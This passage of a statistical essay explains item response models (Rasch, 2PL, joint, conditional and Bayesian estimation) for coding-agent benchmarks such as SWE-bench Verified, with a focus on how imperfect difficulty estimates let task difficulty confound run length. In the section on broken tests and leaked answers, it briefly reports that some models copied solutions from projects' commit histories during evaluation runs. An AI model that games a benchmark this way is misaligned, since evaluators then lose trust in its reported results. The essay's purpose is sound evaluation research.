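A joint fit doubles the ability gap between the two agents with 60 and 20 solo passes, because it must also estimate a difficulty for each of the 80 tasks that only one of them passed. With one pass and one failure on a task, the best-fitting difficulty is exactly halfway between the two agents' abilities, so A's chance of passing depends on half the gap. To match A's 60 passes out of 80, that half-gap has to be ln 3, which makes the full gap 2.20 instead of the correct 1.10. Doubling the number of tasks wouldn't help, because each new task adds another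 difficulty to estimate.

Jerzy Neyman and Elizabeth Scott described this problem for a different kind of model in 1948. *Item Response Theory*, a review by Chen, Li and colleagues (2021), traces its extension to item response models to Erling Andersen in 1970. In the textbook example, many people answer two exam questions, and joint estimation gives a difference in difficulty between the questions that is twice the true value. *Estimation bias correction*, a manual page for Winsteps, a program that uses joint estimation, confirms this result and adds that the bias is usually smaller than the standard error in practice.

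The bias shrinks as the smaller side of the matrix grows. A common correction multiplies the estimates by (k − 1)/k, where k is the size of the side that stays fixed. Truong and Koyejo consider joint estimation adequate for AI benchmarks with more than 100 questions, but that threshold applies to the bias that a short test causes in the difficulties. A matrix of 19 agents and 500 tasks has few agents rather than few tasks, so by the same reasoning the abilities would be stretched by roughly 5%, which matters little for a study of run length. The larger concern is that each difficulty is estimated from only 19 results, whatever the fitting method.

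Conditional maximum likelihood avoids the bias by conditioning on the sufficient totals. For agent D, it uses the probability of D's row given that D passed exactly one task. That probability doesn't depend on D's ability, so the method can estimate the difficulties without estimating any abilities. Rasch set out the principle and Andersen developed the theory. The comparison that gave ln 3 applied the same idea to abilities, since it used only the tasks that exactly one of the two agents passed.

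For the four-agent matrix, conditional estimation gives difficulties of −1.45, 0 and 1.45, a narrower spread than the joint fit's 1.81. At those values, given that D passed exactly one task, there was a 39% chance that it was task 2, whatever D's ability. Estimating the abilities with these difficulties held fixed then gives 2.04 for A and 0.92 for B.

Zeileis used this method for the mathematics exam, after removing the students who had solved none or all of the questions. The method works only for the Rasch model and its close relatives, because more complicated models have no simple total to condition on.

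### Marginal, Bayesian and mixed-model estimation

Marginal maximum likelihood is now the most common method in educational testing. It treats the agents as a sample from a population whose abilities follow a distribution, usually normal. It averages the likelihood over that distribution instead of estimating each agent's ability, and chooses the difficulties that maximize the average. R. Darrell Bock and Murray Aitkin made this practical in 1981 with an algorithm that alternates between two steps. The first uses the current difficulties to calculate how plausible each level of ability is for each agent. The second adjusts the difficulties until the expected pass counts match the actual ones.

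The method's difficulty estimates are consistent, meaning that they approach the true values as the number of agents grows, and it extends to models that the conditional method can't handle. It also works when agents attempted different tasks, as long as the sets overlap enough. Its drawback is that it relies on an assumption about the population of agents. Truong and Koyejo observe that the population of AI models is arbitrary, because it depends on which ones researchers choose to evaluate. If a leaderboard mixes a few dozen weak early agents with many strong recent ones, the distribution of ability may have two peaks rather than follow a bell curve.

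A fully Bayesian analysis makes a similar assumption about every unknown quantity. It starts with a prior, a distribution describing which values are plausible before the results are known, and updates it with the data to get a posterior, which describes which values are plausible afterwards. The posterior gives a range for each ability and difficulty as well as a best guess. The prior also keeps every estimate finite, even for a task that no agent solves.

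With little data, however, the prior can influence the estimates more than the data do. If we give each ability and difficulty in the four-agent matrix a normal prior with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, then take the most probable values, the hardest tasks have an estimated difficulty of only 0.53.

| | Starting logits | Joint | Conditional | With normal priors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent A (5 of 6) | 1.61 | 2.26 | 2.04 | 0.85 |
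| Agent B (4 of 6) | 0.69 | 1.04 | 0.92 | 0.41 |
| Agent C (2 of 6) | −0.69 | −1.04 | −0.92 | −0.41 |
| Agent D (1 of 6) | −1.61 | −2.26 | −2.04 | −0.85 |
| Tasks 1 and 2 | −1.10 | −1.81 | −1.45 | −0.53 |
| Tasks 3 and 4 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Tasks 5 and 6 | 1.10 | 1.81 | 1.45 | 0.53 |

All four columns necessarily have the same order, but the distances differ by a factor of more than three. With only four results per task, the prior has about as much influence as the data. It has much less influence on a leaderboard with more than a hundred agents, and a hierarchical prior reduces the problem further by estimating the spread from the data instead of setting it in advance.

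The standard way to compute a posterior is to draw many random samples from it, which can be slow. Variational inference is faster. It searches for a simple distribution as close as possible to the true posterior, but often makes the estimates look more certain than they are. Ge and colleagues used variational inference with hierarchical priors to fit their Rasch model to coding agents.

The Rasch model is also a special case of mixed-effects logistic regression, a standard tool for grouped data, so researchers can fit it without specialized software. The regression predicts pass or fail and gives each agent and each task a random effect, an adjustment drawn from a normal distribution. An agent's adjustment is its ability, and a task's adjustment, with the sign reversed, is its difficulty. Bulut (2026), in *Model or Scaffold?*, fitted models of this kind to 166 SWE-bench Verified submissions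 with the R package lme4, and each fit took a few minutes.

This approach suits the study of run length well. Chen and colleagues explain that educational testers usually want to measure individuals, while users of mixed models usually want to explain outcomes with observed predictors. Someone studying run length also wants to explain outcomes, and can add length to the regression as another predictor.

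The approach has two weaknesses. The ordinary software fits the Rasch model but not models in which the slope varies from task to task. Also, the standard errors that Bulut reports for abilities leave out the uncertainty in the estimated difficulties. This omission is small with 166 agents but would be larger with 19.

### Discrimination

In the Rasch model, every task separates strong agents from weak ones equally sharply. The two-parameter logistic model, or 2PL, drops that restriction by giving each task a discrimination, a:

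P(pass) = 1 / (1 + exp(−a(θ − b)))

The difficulty is still the point at which an agent has an even chance, and the discrimination determines how quickly the chance changes around it. Here are three tasks with the same difficulty, b = 0:

| Discrimination | Agent at θ = −1 | Agent at θ = 0 | Agent at θ = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 43% | 50% | 57% |
| 1.0 | 27% | 50% | 73% |
| 2.3 | 9% | 50% | 91% |

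Passing the first task is weak evidence of ability, and passing the third is strong evidence. The model therefore weights each pass by the task's discrimination, so the total number of passes is no longer sufficient for estimating ability. Jo and Wilson (2026) point out in *Position* that two agents with the same resolve rate can receive different abilities if they failed on tasks with different discriminations. Likewise, two tasks with the same pass count can have different difficulties. The cancellation is also only partial. The ratio of solo passes on a task becomes exp(a(θ_A − θ_B)), which depends on a but not on b, so the counts from different tasks no longer estimate a single number.

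A task's discrimination means little unless the reader knows the unit of the ability scale. In a 2PL fit, analysts usually fix the unit by setting the standard deviation of ability to 1. Agents that differ widely in ability will then produce large discriminations on nearly every task. Bulut found a median discrimination of 2.3 on SWE-bench Verified, which probably reflects the wide range of agents on the leaderboard as well as the quality of the tasks.

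A value near zero is more informative, because it means that strong and weak agents pass the task about equally often, so something other than general ability must decide the outcome. The tests may pass a patch on one run and fail it on another, or they may require something that isn't in the issue. The pylint task from the first section could plausibly have a value near zero, since passing it may depend on luck or on having seen the human fix in training.

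A negative value means that weaker agents pass the task more often than stronger ones. A teacher who saw this pattern in an exam question would check the answer key. In a coding benchmark, the cause might be tests that accept a superficial patch but reject a more thorough one that changes some other behavior. A negative value can also arise by chance when there are few agents, so it is a reason to read the task and its tests rather than to delete the task.

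Some fitting methods rule out negative values of *a*. *Stress-Testing the Reasoning Competence of LLMs With Proofs Under Minimal Formalism* (2026) fits a 2PL to the results of just 24 language models and estimates the logarithm of *a*, which forces *a* to be positive. This makes the fit more stable, but a faulty task would then tend to get a value near zero and be harder to distinguish from a merely noisy one.

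Estimating discriminations stably takes much more data than estimating difficulties. In the four-agent matrix, task 3 separates A and B from C and D perfectly. A steeper curve always fits such a task better, so its estimated discrimination grows without limit. Tasks 1 and 5 also split the agents perfectly, and maximum likelihood can't fit a 2PL to this matrix.

The same thing can happen in much larger matrices. In *Item Response Theory for AI Safety*, Fonseca Rivera, Shah and colleagues (2026) collected the answers of up to 192 language models to eight safety benchmarks. They divided the models at random into two halves, fitted a 2PL to each half, and picked the 25 questions with the highest discriminations in the first half. In the second half, those questions kept only 28% of their discrimination on AdvBench and 38% on HarmBench. These fits used no priors, and most of their extreme values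 were evidently due to chance. Adding priors raised the proportions kept to 68% and 76%.

Even so, Fonseca Rivera and colleagues preferred the 2PL, because statistical tests rejected equal discriminations on all eight benchmarks. They saw little benefit in models that add a chance of guessing correctly. There is even less reason to use such models for coding tasks, since an agent can't produce a working patch by picking one of four options.

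When tasks have unequal discriminations, followers of Rasch would remove those that don't fit his model, because they hold that such tasks don't measure the same thing as the others. Most other users of item response theory would keep the tasks and use a model that describes them. Truong and Koyejo use the simpler Rasch model where it fits adequately. The Rasch model also suits a study of run length because its difficulties follow directly from the pass counts, so a reader can check them. A 2PL fitted to 19 agents would add 500 discriminations that the data can barely support.

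### What the model assumes

Both models assume that ability has a single dimension, so two agents with θ = 1 should have the same chance of passing any given task. Their chances may differ if one is especially good at web frameworks and the other at numerical code. Many of the tasks in SWE-bench Verified come from Django, so an ability estimate based on that benchmark would give extra weight to skill with Django, and the model's predictions for the web specialist would be inaccurate on other kinds of task.

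They also assume that the cells are independent once we know θ and b, so only differences in ability produce correlations between tasks. The columns of any matrix will still be strongly correlated, because strong agents pass most tasks and weak ones fail most. Rasch himself pointed out that this is consistent with the assumption, because the independence is conditional on ability.

The assumption that results are independent is less plausible for coding agents, because many of them share a scaffold. If a scaffold's editing tool mishandles some file type, all the agents that use it may fail the same tasks together. The matrix then contains less independent evidence than its number of cells suggests, and the estimates will look more precise than they are.

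Jo and Wilson object more generally that the errors of AI systems shift systematically with the wording of a question, the sampling settings and the surrounding prompt, whereas item response models require errors to be random noise around an underlying ability. Every agent here receives the same issue text, so wording that confuses all of them makes the task harder, and b includes that effect. But wording that confuses only agents built on one particular language model violates the assumption, because neither θ nor b can represent it.

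The probability can also be read in two ways. A 73% chance on a task could mean that the agent would pass 73 of 100 repeated runs, or that 73% of agents with that ability would pass, while each agent would always pass or always fail. Chen and colleagues describe both readings, which can't be told apart from a matrix with one run per cell. If the first is right, a failed run might have passed on another try, so its length could help explain why it didn't. If the second is right, the failure was certain, and any unusual length might just reflect how that agent behaves on tasks it can't do.

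Under either reading, the chance of passing in the model depends only on θ and b, not on run length. The model gives a 20-step run and a 200-step run the same chance of passing if the gap between θ and b is the same. A researcher can test this by adding run length to the model, but a fair test requires good estimates of difficulty.

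## Checking whether the difficulty estimates can be trusted

A fitted difficulty can distort results on run length even if the item response model is right. The estimate may be imprecise because too few agents attempted the task, or it may be precise but reflect something other than how hard the work is, such as tests that reject good patches.

### Few agents and many tasks

School exams, like the one Zeileis analyzed, usually have many pupils and few questions. Agent benchmarks are the reverse, with 500 tasks but only 19 agents in Mehtiyev and Assunção's data and 166 submissions in Bulut's. The imbalance is even greater in some studies of language models. *Lost in Benchmarks?* (Zhou, Huang and colleagues, 2026) analyzed 41,871 questions from 11 benchmarks, using answers from only 12 models.

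The precision of an ability estimate depends on the number of tasks, while the precision of a difficulty estimate depends on the number of agents. In the Rasch model, each result adds P(1 − P) to the information about a task's difficulty, where P is the agent's probability of passing. This amount is largest, at 0.25, when P is 0.5. The standard error, which is the typical size of the error due to chance, is 1 divided by the square root of the total information. It is therefore at least 1/√(19 × 0.25) = 0.46 logits with 19 agents, and at least 0.16 logits with 166 runs.

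| Each agent's chance of passing | Standard error, 19 agents | Standard error, 166 agents |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.46 | 0.16 |
| 20% or 80% | 0.57 | 0.19 |
| 10% or 90% | 0.76 | 0.26 |
| 5% or 95% | 1.05 | 0.36 |

Even a standard error of 0.46 is large. A 95% interval extends about 0.9 logits each way, so if the estimate gives an average agent an even chance on a task, the true chance could plausibly be anywhere from 29% to 71%. Real agents also differ in ability, so few have an even chance on the same task, and this makes the error larger. Bulut's ability estimates give an idea of how much larger. Each was based on 500 results, so their standard errors could have been as low as 0.09, but the median was 0.14.

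The 19 agents also use only 14 language models between them, and agents with the same model tend to get the same results. Mehtiyev and Assunção found that two agents using Claude Opus 4.5 had the same outcome on 93% of tasks, and agents using Claude 4 Sonnet agreed on 85% to 88%. Two strong agents would agree on many tasks even with different models. But if agents with the same model always got the same results, the matrix would contain only 14 useful rows, and the best possible standard error would rise to 0.53.

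### Tasks that every agent passes or fails

The 29 tasks that all 19 agents passed and the 55 that all 19 failed have finite difficulty estimates only if the analyst uses a prior, and those estimates depend heavily on the choice of prior.

Suppose 19 agents, all with ability 0, fail the same task. With a normal prior centered on zero, those same failures give a most probable difficulty of 2.1 if the prior's standard deviation is 1, 2.7 if it is 1.5, and 3.8 if it is 3. If 166 such agents fail the task instead of 19, the estimate with a standard deviation of 1.5 rises from 2.7 to 4.4.

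A Rasch fit to a complete matrix would also give all 55 unsolved tasks the same difficulty, although some may be only slightly too hard for these agents and others impossible. Data from more agents would help to distinguish them. In Bulut's larger collection, only 27 tasks remained unsolved, and no task was solved by every run. That collection probably includes the 19 agents, since both came from the same leaderboard. If so, other agents solved about half of the 55 tasks.

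The unsolved tasks account for about a quarter of the failed runs in the 19-agent data. Their share of the computation was slightly larger than their share of the tasks, so their runs were probably a little longer than average. If the prior sets their difficulty too low, the model will predict that some of these runs pass, and run length may appear to explain failures that were due to difficulty. Repeating the analysis without the 84 uncontested tasks can avoid this problem, and those tasks offer no same-task comparisons anyway.

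### Checking the fit

Some bad fits are easy to spot. *Large Language Models Can Follow Instructions, But Not Many at Once* (2026) reports that a 2PL fitted to the results of 15 models did not converge and gave difficulties from −31.9 to 25.2. In a Rasch model, a gap of 25 logits would mean odds of about 70 billion to one, which results from 15 models can't establish. The fitting procedure penalized extreme discriminations, so the optimizer spread out the abilities and difficulties instead. The paper cites a rule of thumb that a stable 2PL needs at least 200 test-takers.

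Its simpler one-parameter (Rasch) fit did converge and preserved the original ranking of the models. This is little reassurance, because a Rasch fit to a complete matrix always preserves the ranking, even when it describes the data badly.

A Bayesian fit that draws random samples from the posterior needs different checks. *Your Benchmark Is an Empirical Measure Over Difficulty* (2026) uses three. The Gelman–Rubin statistic compares several independent chains of samples, and should be close to 1 if they have settled on the same distribution. The effective sample size estimates how many independent samples would give as much information as the chains do. The third check counts divergent transitions, which are steps where the sampler failed to follow the shape of the posterior.

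These checks can confirm that the program worked correctly, but not that the data contain enough information. A researcher can investigate the latter by fitting the model to different sets of agents and comparing the difficulty estimates. *What Does MMLU Actually Measure?* (2026) divided 1,000 language models into two random halves and estimated the difficulty of 14,042 exam questions from each. The two sets of estimates had a correlation of 0.992. A coding benchmark is unlikely to match this, since estimates from halves of 9 and 10 agents would have standard errors of at least 0.63. The correlation may also be inflated, because the 1,000 models included only 869 distinct versions and 50 combinations of model family and size. Closely related models in opposite halves would make the estimates agree more than unrelated models would.

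With few agents, leaving out one at a time is more practical. *Your Benchmark Is an Empirical Measure Over Difficulty* did this with 12 models, and the lowest correlation was about 0.91. Each refit still included 11 models, so even this seemingly high value suggests that one model can noticeably rearrange the difficulties.

### Simulations with known difficulties

Fits that agree with each other could still share the same error. Simulations can test accuracy directly, because the researcher chooses the true difficulties. In *Can We Trust Item Response Theory for AI Evaluation?*, Jiang, Kwon and colleagues (2026) simulated results under three item response models, using realistic question parameters and ability distributions from six language-model benchmarks. They then checked how well four fitting methods recovered the values they had put in. The methods were marginal maximum likelihood,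 random sampling from the posterior, variational inference and a neural network of the type used by Zhou and colleagues.

Across 18,000 simulation conditions, Jiang and colleagues found that classical methods could become impractical on large benchmarks. The methods that could handle more data sometimes gave unreliable difficulties and rankings, especially when there were few models or when ability did not follow a normal distribution. Both conditions apply here, because there are only 19 coding agents, ten with resolve rates between 65% and 79% and nine spread between 15% and 53%. But 500 tasks is not many by the study's standards, and Bulut's fits were quick, so there is little need for a faster but less reliable method.

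Bulut reports that Jiang and colleagues found poor recovery of question parameters with 30 test-takers, and that they recommend simulating from one's own fitted model. He did this with 160 artificial leaderboards of 27 to 54 runs each. The estimated difficulties correlated with the true ones at 0.96 on average. This result is more encouraging than Jiang and colleagues', perhaps because Bulut's model had no discrimination parameters to estimate.

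But a correlation of 0.96 still leaves a typical error of about 0.4 logits, given that the true difficulties in his simulation had a standard deviation of 1.5. He also assumed that the Rasch model was correct and every task was fair, so the simulation measured only the error due to chance.

### How imprecision preserves the confounder

The invented agent from the first section took 20 steps on easy tasks and 40 on hard ones, and its failed runs averaged 12.8 steps more than its passed runs. If every task is correctly labeled as easy or hard, this gap disappears within each group.

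Suppose instead that the labels are right for 80% of tasks and the errors are random. The 100 tasks labeled "easy" now include 20 hard ones. On average, 65.6 of the passed runs in this group take 20 steps and 3.6 take 40, for a mean length of 21.0. Of the failed runs, an average of 14.4 take 20 steps and 16.4 take 40, for a mean of 30.6. Failed runs are still 9.6 steps longer on average, and the gap is the same among tasks labeled "hard".

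| Labels that are correct | Extra steps in failed runs with the same label |
|---|---|
| 50% (no better than chance) | 12.8 |
| 80% | 9.6 |
| 95% | 3.6 |
| 100% | 0 |

Labels that are 80% correct remove only a quarter of the gap. Collecting more runs without improving the labels would leave the rest of the gap in place and make it more statistically significant, and a researcher could easily mistake it for a real effect of length.

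The same thing happens with a numerical difficulty. In a linear regression that predicts failure from length and an imprecise difficulty, the share of the confounding that remains is

(1 − λ) / (1 − λρ²)

Here ρ is the correlation between length and true difficulty, and λ is the reliability of the difficulty estimates, meaning the proportion of their variance that reflects real differences between tasks. If true difficulties have a standard deviation of 1.5 logits, as in Bulut's simulation, then λ = 1.5² / (1.5² + SE²), where SE is the standard error of the estimates.

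Suppose ρ is 0.4, a moderate value compared with the correlations of 0.13 to 0.57 (ignoring sign) that Mehtiyev and Assunção found between length and resolve rate. With 19 agents, 10% of the confounding remains at the best possible standard error and 24% at a standard error of 0.76. With 166 agents, 1% and 3% remain. These figures are rough because they come from a linear model, and pass-fail outcomes need a logistic one.

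Random errors in the difficulty estimates would weaken the original pattern, in which failed runs are longer, but wouldn't be expected to reverse it. If failed runs are still slightly longer after an adjustment with 19 agents, imprecision may fully explain the remaining difference. If passed runs become longer, something else must be responsible for the reversal.

### A run's own result

These calculations assume that the difficulty estimate doesn't depend on the run under study. But a difficulty estimate fitted to the whole matrix is partly based on that run's result, which can make difficulty appear to influence length when it doesn't.

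If 19 agents each had an even chance on every task, no task would be harder than another, but pass rates would still vary by luck. Each agent's result is one of the 19 in the average, so it would have a correlation of 1/√19 ≈ 0.23 with the task's pass rate. If failure made one agent's runs longer, with a correlation of 0.4 between failure and run length, the pass rate would have a correlation of about −0.09 with that agent's run length. The agent would seem to take more steps on harder tasks, even though all the tasks were equally hard.

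Mehtiyev and Assunção included each agent's own result when they correlated its run lengths with the tasks' resolve rates. The effect should be smaller in their data because the tasks differ in difficulty. It could account for a little of the weakest correlation, −0.13, but almost none of the strongest, −0.57. Calculating each task's difficulty from the other 18 agents would remove the effect and raise the best possible standard error only from 0.46 to 0.47. Leaving out other agents that use the same model would be safer still, since their results partly duplicate the excluded agent's.

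Exact matching is an exception. Under the Rasch model, once we know that 10 of 19 agents passed a task, the chance that a particular agent was one of them depends only on the agents' abilities. The task's difficulty cancels, just as agent D's ability did when we knew it had passed exactly one task. A researcher can therefore compare an agent's passed and failed runs on tasks with the same total pass count, and difficulty will not confound the comparison even if the matrix is small. Difficulty cancels here only if the count includes the agent's own result, the tasks have equal discrimination, and the agents don't have different specialties.

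### Broken tests and leaked answers

A task's difficulty depends on how often agents fail it, whatever the reason, and some failures have little to do with the work the task requires. In a 2026 audit, *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, OpenAI estimated that about 30% of the 731 public tasks in SWE-Bench Pro are broken. An automated filter flagged 286 tasks. AI agents that could run the code then investigated them, and after a researcher reviewed the findings, OpenAI counted 200 as broken. In a separate review, with five software engineers assigned to each flagged task, the count was 249. Neither review covered the tasks the filter had not flagged.

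OpenAI found four main kinds of fault. Three make a task look harder than it is: tests that require details the instructions don't mention, instructions that omit a requirement the tests enforce, and instructions that point the agent toward the wrong behavior. The fourth, tests that check too little, makes a task look easier. OpenAI withdrew its recommendation of the benchmark, but Ganhotra (2026), in *Stop Over-Trusting AI Coding Leaderboards*, notes that OpenAI did not release labels for individual tasks. Other researchers therefore can't simply remove the broken tasks and refit the model.

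SWE-bench Verified has similar faults. Among the 138 tasks in the earlier audit, OpenAI found that 35.5% had tests that were too strict about implementation details, and 18.8% had tests for behavior the issue didn't describe. The tests for `sympy-18199`, for example, cover three separate issues, but the agent sees only one. The audit found about 82 faulty tasks altogether, or 16% of the benchmark. It focused on tasks a strong model often failed, so the proportion among the remaining tasks could be quite different.

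When a task has an unfair test, an agent may write a sound patch, confirm that it works and submit it after an ordinary number of steps, but still fail. Another task may have the same pass rate because the bug takes a long time to find. The Rasch model gives these two tasks the same difficulty, so matching on difficulty would not match them on the amount of work required. Run length probably depends on the amount of work, so some confounding would remain even with thousands of agents.

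Correlating the results on each task with the agents' totals on the others can help find faulty tasks. As with discrimination, a value near or below zero is a reason to inspect the task. Stanford AIMS Lab reports that up to 84% of the benchmark questions flagged using this and related statistics were faulty. None of these statistics can be computed for a task that every agent fails, so someone has to read the tests for the 55 unsolved tasks.

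Leaked answers make tasks look easier, but only for agents whose models have seen the answers. OpenAI reported that GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that it considered almost impossible. One of them, `django-14725`, needed a parameter called `edit_only` that the issue didn't clearly require. In its reasoning, GPT-5.2 mentioned the version of Django that had introduced the parameter. An agent that remembers the fix can probably pass in a short run, which would make passed runs shorter than failed runs on the same task. A single difficulty estimate can't represent a task that is easy for an agent that remembers the fix and hard for one that doesn't.

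Leaks can also occur during a run. The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken* reports that the evaluation company Artificial Analysis had already dropped SWE-Bench Pro because some models copied solutions from the projects' commit histories. Unlike memorization, such copying should be visible in the trajectory, so researchers could look for it before fitting the item response model.

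### Patches that pass but wouldn't be merged

In March 2026, METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, compared the automated grader with the judgment of people who maintain the software. Four maintainers from three SWE-bench Verified projects reviewed 296 AI-written patches and 47 of the original human patches, without knowing whether an AI or a human had written each one. They accepted only 68% of the human patches, even though the projects had merged all of them. After adjusting for this, METR found that maintainers would reject about half of the AI patches that passed the tests. Some had poor style, while others broke unrelated code or failed to fix the bug.

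When a task's tests are lenient, passing them may be much easier than producing acceptable work. This could affect the result for run length. If some agents submit a crude patch early while others keep working until the patch is clean, both pass the tests. Only the clean patch would pass under a stricter standard, so successful runs might be longer on average under that standard. This is a conjecture, because METR's study doesn't report run lengths.

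METR also asked maintainers to review a sample of patches that the grader had rejected, and they found valid patches on only one of 27 issues. This does not necessarily contradict the 59.4% fault rate in OpenAI's audit, because OpenAI chose tasks that its model struggled to solve, while METR looked at a few dozen patches from three projects. A patch can also be wrong even if the tests are unfair. The grader's mistakes are probably concentrated among the hardest tasks, where they do the most harm to a study that uses difficulty as a control.

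### Predicting difficulty from the code

A difficulty measure that didn't use the results of the agents under study would avoid the problems caused by a run's own result and by a small number of agents. *What Makes Software Issue Resolution Tasks Difficult for Agents?* (Al-Haque and Johnson, 2026) tries to predict success from fixed properties of each task. It uses 45,769 tasks from 1,553 code repositories, with an average of 4.8 runs per task by the same agent, Qwen3-Coder in OpenHands. Its 54 measurements describe the human patch, the repository and the wording of the issue.

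The best model, trained on 80% of the tasks and tested on the rest, had an AUC of 0.863 for predicting whether any run would succeed. This means it gave a randomly chosen solved task a higher chance of success than a randomly chosen unsolved one 86.3% of the time. The most important measurements were how many lines the human patch deleted, how many separate places it changed, and how far apart those places were. Patch measurements and repository properties together accounted for almost all of the accuracy. Issue wording added very little overall, although it mattered more for tasks of medium difficulty.

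Despite their high AUC, these predictions would control poorly for difficulty, because they explained only about 41% of the variation in pass rates. With λ at 0.41 and ρ still at 0.4, the earlier formula gives about 63% of the confounding remaining. The 63% is probably somewhat too high, because part of the unexplained variation is chance from having only a handful of runs.

The predictions may also work less well on other benchmarks. Al-Haque and Johnson split their data by task, not by repository, so tasks from the same project could appear in both training and testing. Each repository had about 29 tasks on average, so the model may have learned which projects were easy for this agent. Repository properties alone explained 35% of the variation in pass rates. But in Bulut's analysis of the 12 repositories in SWE-bench Verified, a task's repository explained only 7% of the variance in difficulty.

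All of the runs also came from one agent, and large repositories might hinder another agent less. The most useful measurements require the human patch, which exists for benchmark tasks but not for a new bug that a developer wants an agent to fix.

### Human estimates and the 12 small fixes

Human time estimates don't require running any agents, but the ones for SWE-bench Verified are coarse. They put 91% of tasks in two categories, under 15 minutes and 15 minutes to an hour, and two tasks in the same category can have very different pass rates.

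Human estimates and patch size most clearly fail to predict difficulty for the 12 unsolved tasks with small patches. The human fixes changed two to eight lines, and annotators put four tasks in the shortest category and eight in the next. Mehtiyev and Assunção compared these tasks with 25 similarly small ones that every agent solved. Patches averaged 4.75 changed lines for the unsolved tasks and 3.76 for the solved ones, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

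They then compared the groups on 90 properties and found five differences with p < 0.05, about as many as we would expect by chance. The strongest is harder to attribute to chance. The unsolved tasks averaged 2.42 tests that the fix had to turn from failing to passing, compared with 1.24 for the solved ones (p < 0.001), and more tests give a patch more ways to fail. But this difference was no longer significant among the very smallest patches, and three of the 12 unsolved tasks had only one such test.

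The trajectories were more informative. In `matplotlib-23476`, saving and reloading a figure on a high-resolution screen doubles its resolution each time. The human fix is a three-line change that restores the original value before saving. The best agent spent 61 steps on the problem and found the right file, but tried to stop the doubling by editing four other files that handle the display. Finding the right place for the small fix was not easy, and no measurement of the patch would show that.

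Some of the 12 may be unfair as well as hard. In `django-10999`, the best agent followed the fix suggested in the issue, while the human patch used a different design. The issue's suggestion resembles the misleading instructions that OpenAI found in SWE-Bench Pro. The pass-fail record doesn't show whether an agent misunderstood the program or was misled by the issue.

Al-Haque and Johnson suggest using their measurements in an item response model, along with the agents' results. The measurements would help most where the results are least informative, including on the 55 unsolved tasks, which would no longer all get the same difficulty estimate. But if the model learned to associate small patches with easy tasks, it would lower its difficulty estimates for the 12 small fixes, which are hard despite their size.

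## When the model changes a comparison between agents

When all agents have attempted the same tasks, the Rasch model ranks them in the same order as their resolve rates, so errors in the difficulty estimates can't change the ranking. Item response theory therefore can't correct the order of a complete leaderboard. That order didn't need correcting for run length, which affects neither the resolve rate nor θ, although the confounder did distort how researchers interpreted long runs.

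The same is true of repeated runs. *Ranking Reasoning LLMs under Test-Time Scaling*, a 2026 paper on ranking methods, notes that the model can then be fitted using only the number of passes for each agent and task. If every agent attempts every task five times, the agent with the most passes still comes first.

A 2PL model can reorder agents, but it changes little on SWE-bench Verified. Bulut fitted both models to 166 submissions and found that the 2PL fitted better, but the two sets of ability estimates correlated at 0.995. *Coding Agents Have Converged* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2026), an audit of 134 submissions to the same leaderboard, reports a correlation of 0.971 between 2PL ability and score.

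Individual systems can change rank substantially even when ability and accuracy are highly correlated. *Adaptive Testing for LLM Evaluation* (2025) reports correlations of 0.96 and 0.99 between the two on two language-model benchmarks, yet 23–31% of models moved more than ten places. It attributes this to extra credit for difficult questions. However, the Rasch model gives no such credit on complete data, and a 2PL model gives extra credit to discriminating questions, whether hard or easy. Ten places may also be a tiny difference in score if many models have similar scores.

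Ability estimates can also seem to show differences between models that their scores hide. On one safety benchmark in *Efficient Safety Benchmarking via Item Response Theory* (2026), 67 of 77 models scored above 0.95, while their estimated abilities ranged from 1.19 to 6.06. Much of this spread probably comes from the logit scale. Scores of 0.957 and 0.999 have logits of 3.1 and 6.9, so converting them to logits separates them by 3.8 without any information about individual questions.

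### Agents that attempted different tasks

Resolve rates can mislead when one agent attempts easier tasks than another. Suppose easy tasks have b = −1 and hard tasks have b = 1. Agent A (θ = 0) attempts mostly easy tasks, and agent B, which is slightly better (θ = 0.5), attempts mostly hard ones.

| | Easy tasks | Hard tasks | Expected passes out of 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent A (θ = 0) | 73% of 80 | 27% of 20 | 64 |
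| Agent B (θ = 0.5) | 82% of 20 | 38% of 80 | 47 |

B is better on both kinds of task, but A's resolve rate is 17 percentage points higher. The Rasch model, fitted to the tasks each agent attempted, gives a θ of about 0 for A's 64 passes and 0.5 for B's 47, so it correctly ranks B higher. With only 100 results per agent, the difference has a standard error of 0.31 logits, so A would still rank higher by chance about 5% of the time.

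If the tasks came with these labels, we wouldn't need the model. Comparing the agents separately on easy and hard tasks gives the right order, and averaging each agent's two rates gives 50% for A and 60% for B. Item response theory does much the same thing when nobody has labeled the tasks.

Without labels, the model has to estimate task difficulty from shared tasks or other agents' results. Suppose the benchmark has 80 easy and 80 hard tasks, and A and B both attempted 20 of each. If there are no other agents, the 120 tasks that only one of them attempted don't help compare them, because the task's difficulty can explain any single result. Among the 40 shared tasks, we would expect about ten that only B passes and about six that only A passes, a difference that chance could easily reverse. If other agents had attempted tasks from both A's set and B's set, the model could use far more of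 the results.

If no chain of shared tasks and agents connects A to B, their abilities are measured from separate arbitrary zeros, so the passes and failures can't establish which agent is better. A program that uses a prior would still rank A against B, but that comparison would depend on the prior.

*The Scaling Law of Evaluation Failure* (Kang, 2026) simulated this problem with ten systems and ten tasks, varying how many results were missing and how much the tasks differed in difficulty. When the missing results depended on difficulty, some systems faced mostly easy tasks. In the worst case, with 70% of the results missing, the rank correlation between average scores and true abilities fell to 0.24. When results were missing at random, it never fell below 0.77. The 2PL's correlation stayed at 0.993 or above even when the missing results depended on difficulty.

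These are the best results we could expect from the model, because Kang generated the data from a 2PL, gave each system 100 trials on each task it attempted, and required enough overlap in tasks to link the systems. A coding leaderboard usually has one trial per task. Kang recommends plain averages when over 95% of the results are present and the tasks are similar in difficulty.

Mehtiyev and Assunção's matrix is 98.7% complete, but the 126 missing runs belong to three agents, an average of 42 each. An agent that passes half of the 458 tasks it attempts has a resolve rate of 50% if we ignore the missing runs and 45.8% if we count them as failures. Item response theory can adjust for the difficulty of the missing tasks, but not for runs that are missing because they were going badly. If a run timed out while the agent was stuck, leaving it out would overstate the agent's ability.

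### Short tests and combined leaderboards

An adaptive test gives agents different tasks. After each result, it updates its estimate of the agent's ability and picks the unused task whose difficulty is closest to that estimate. Stronger agents therefore get harder tasks, and every agent should pass about half of its tasks. Because raw pass rates would be similar for all agents, comparing them requires the model's ability estimates.

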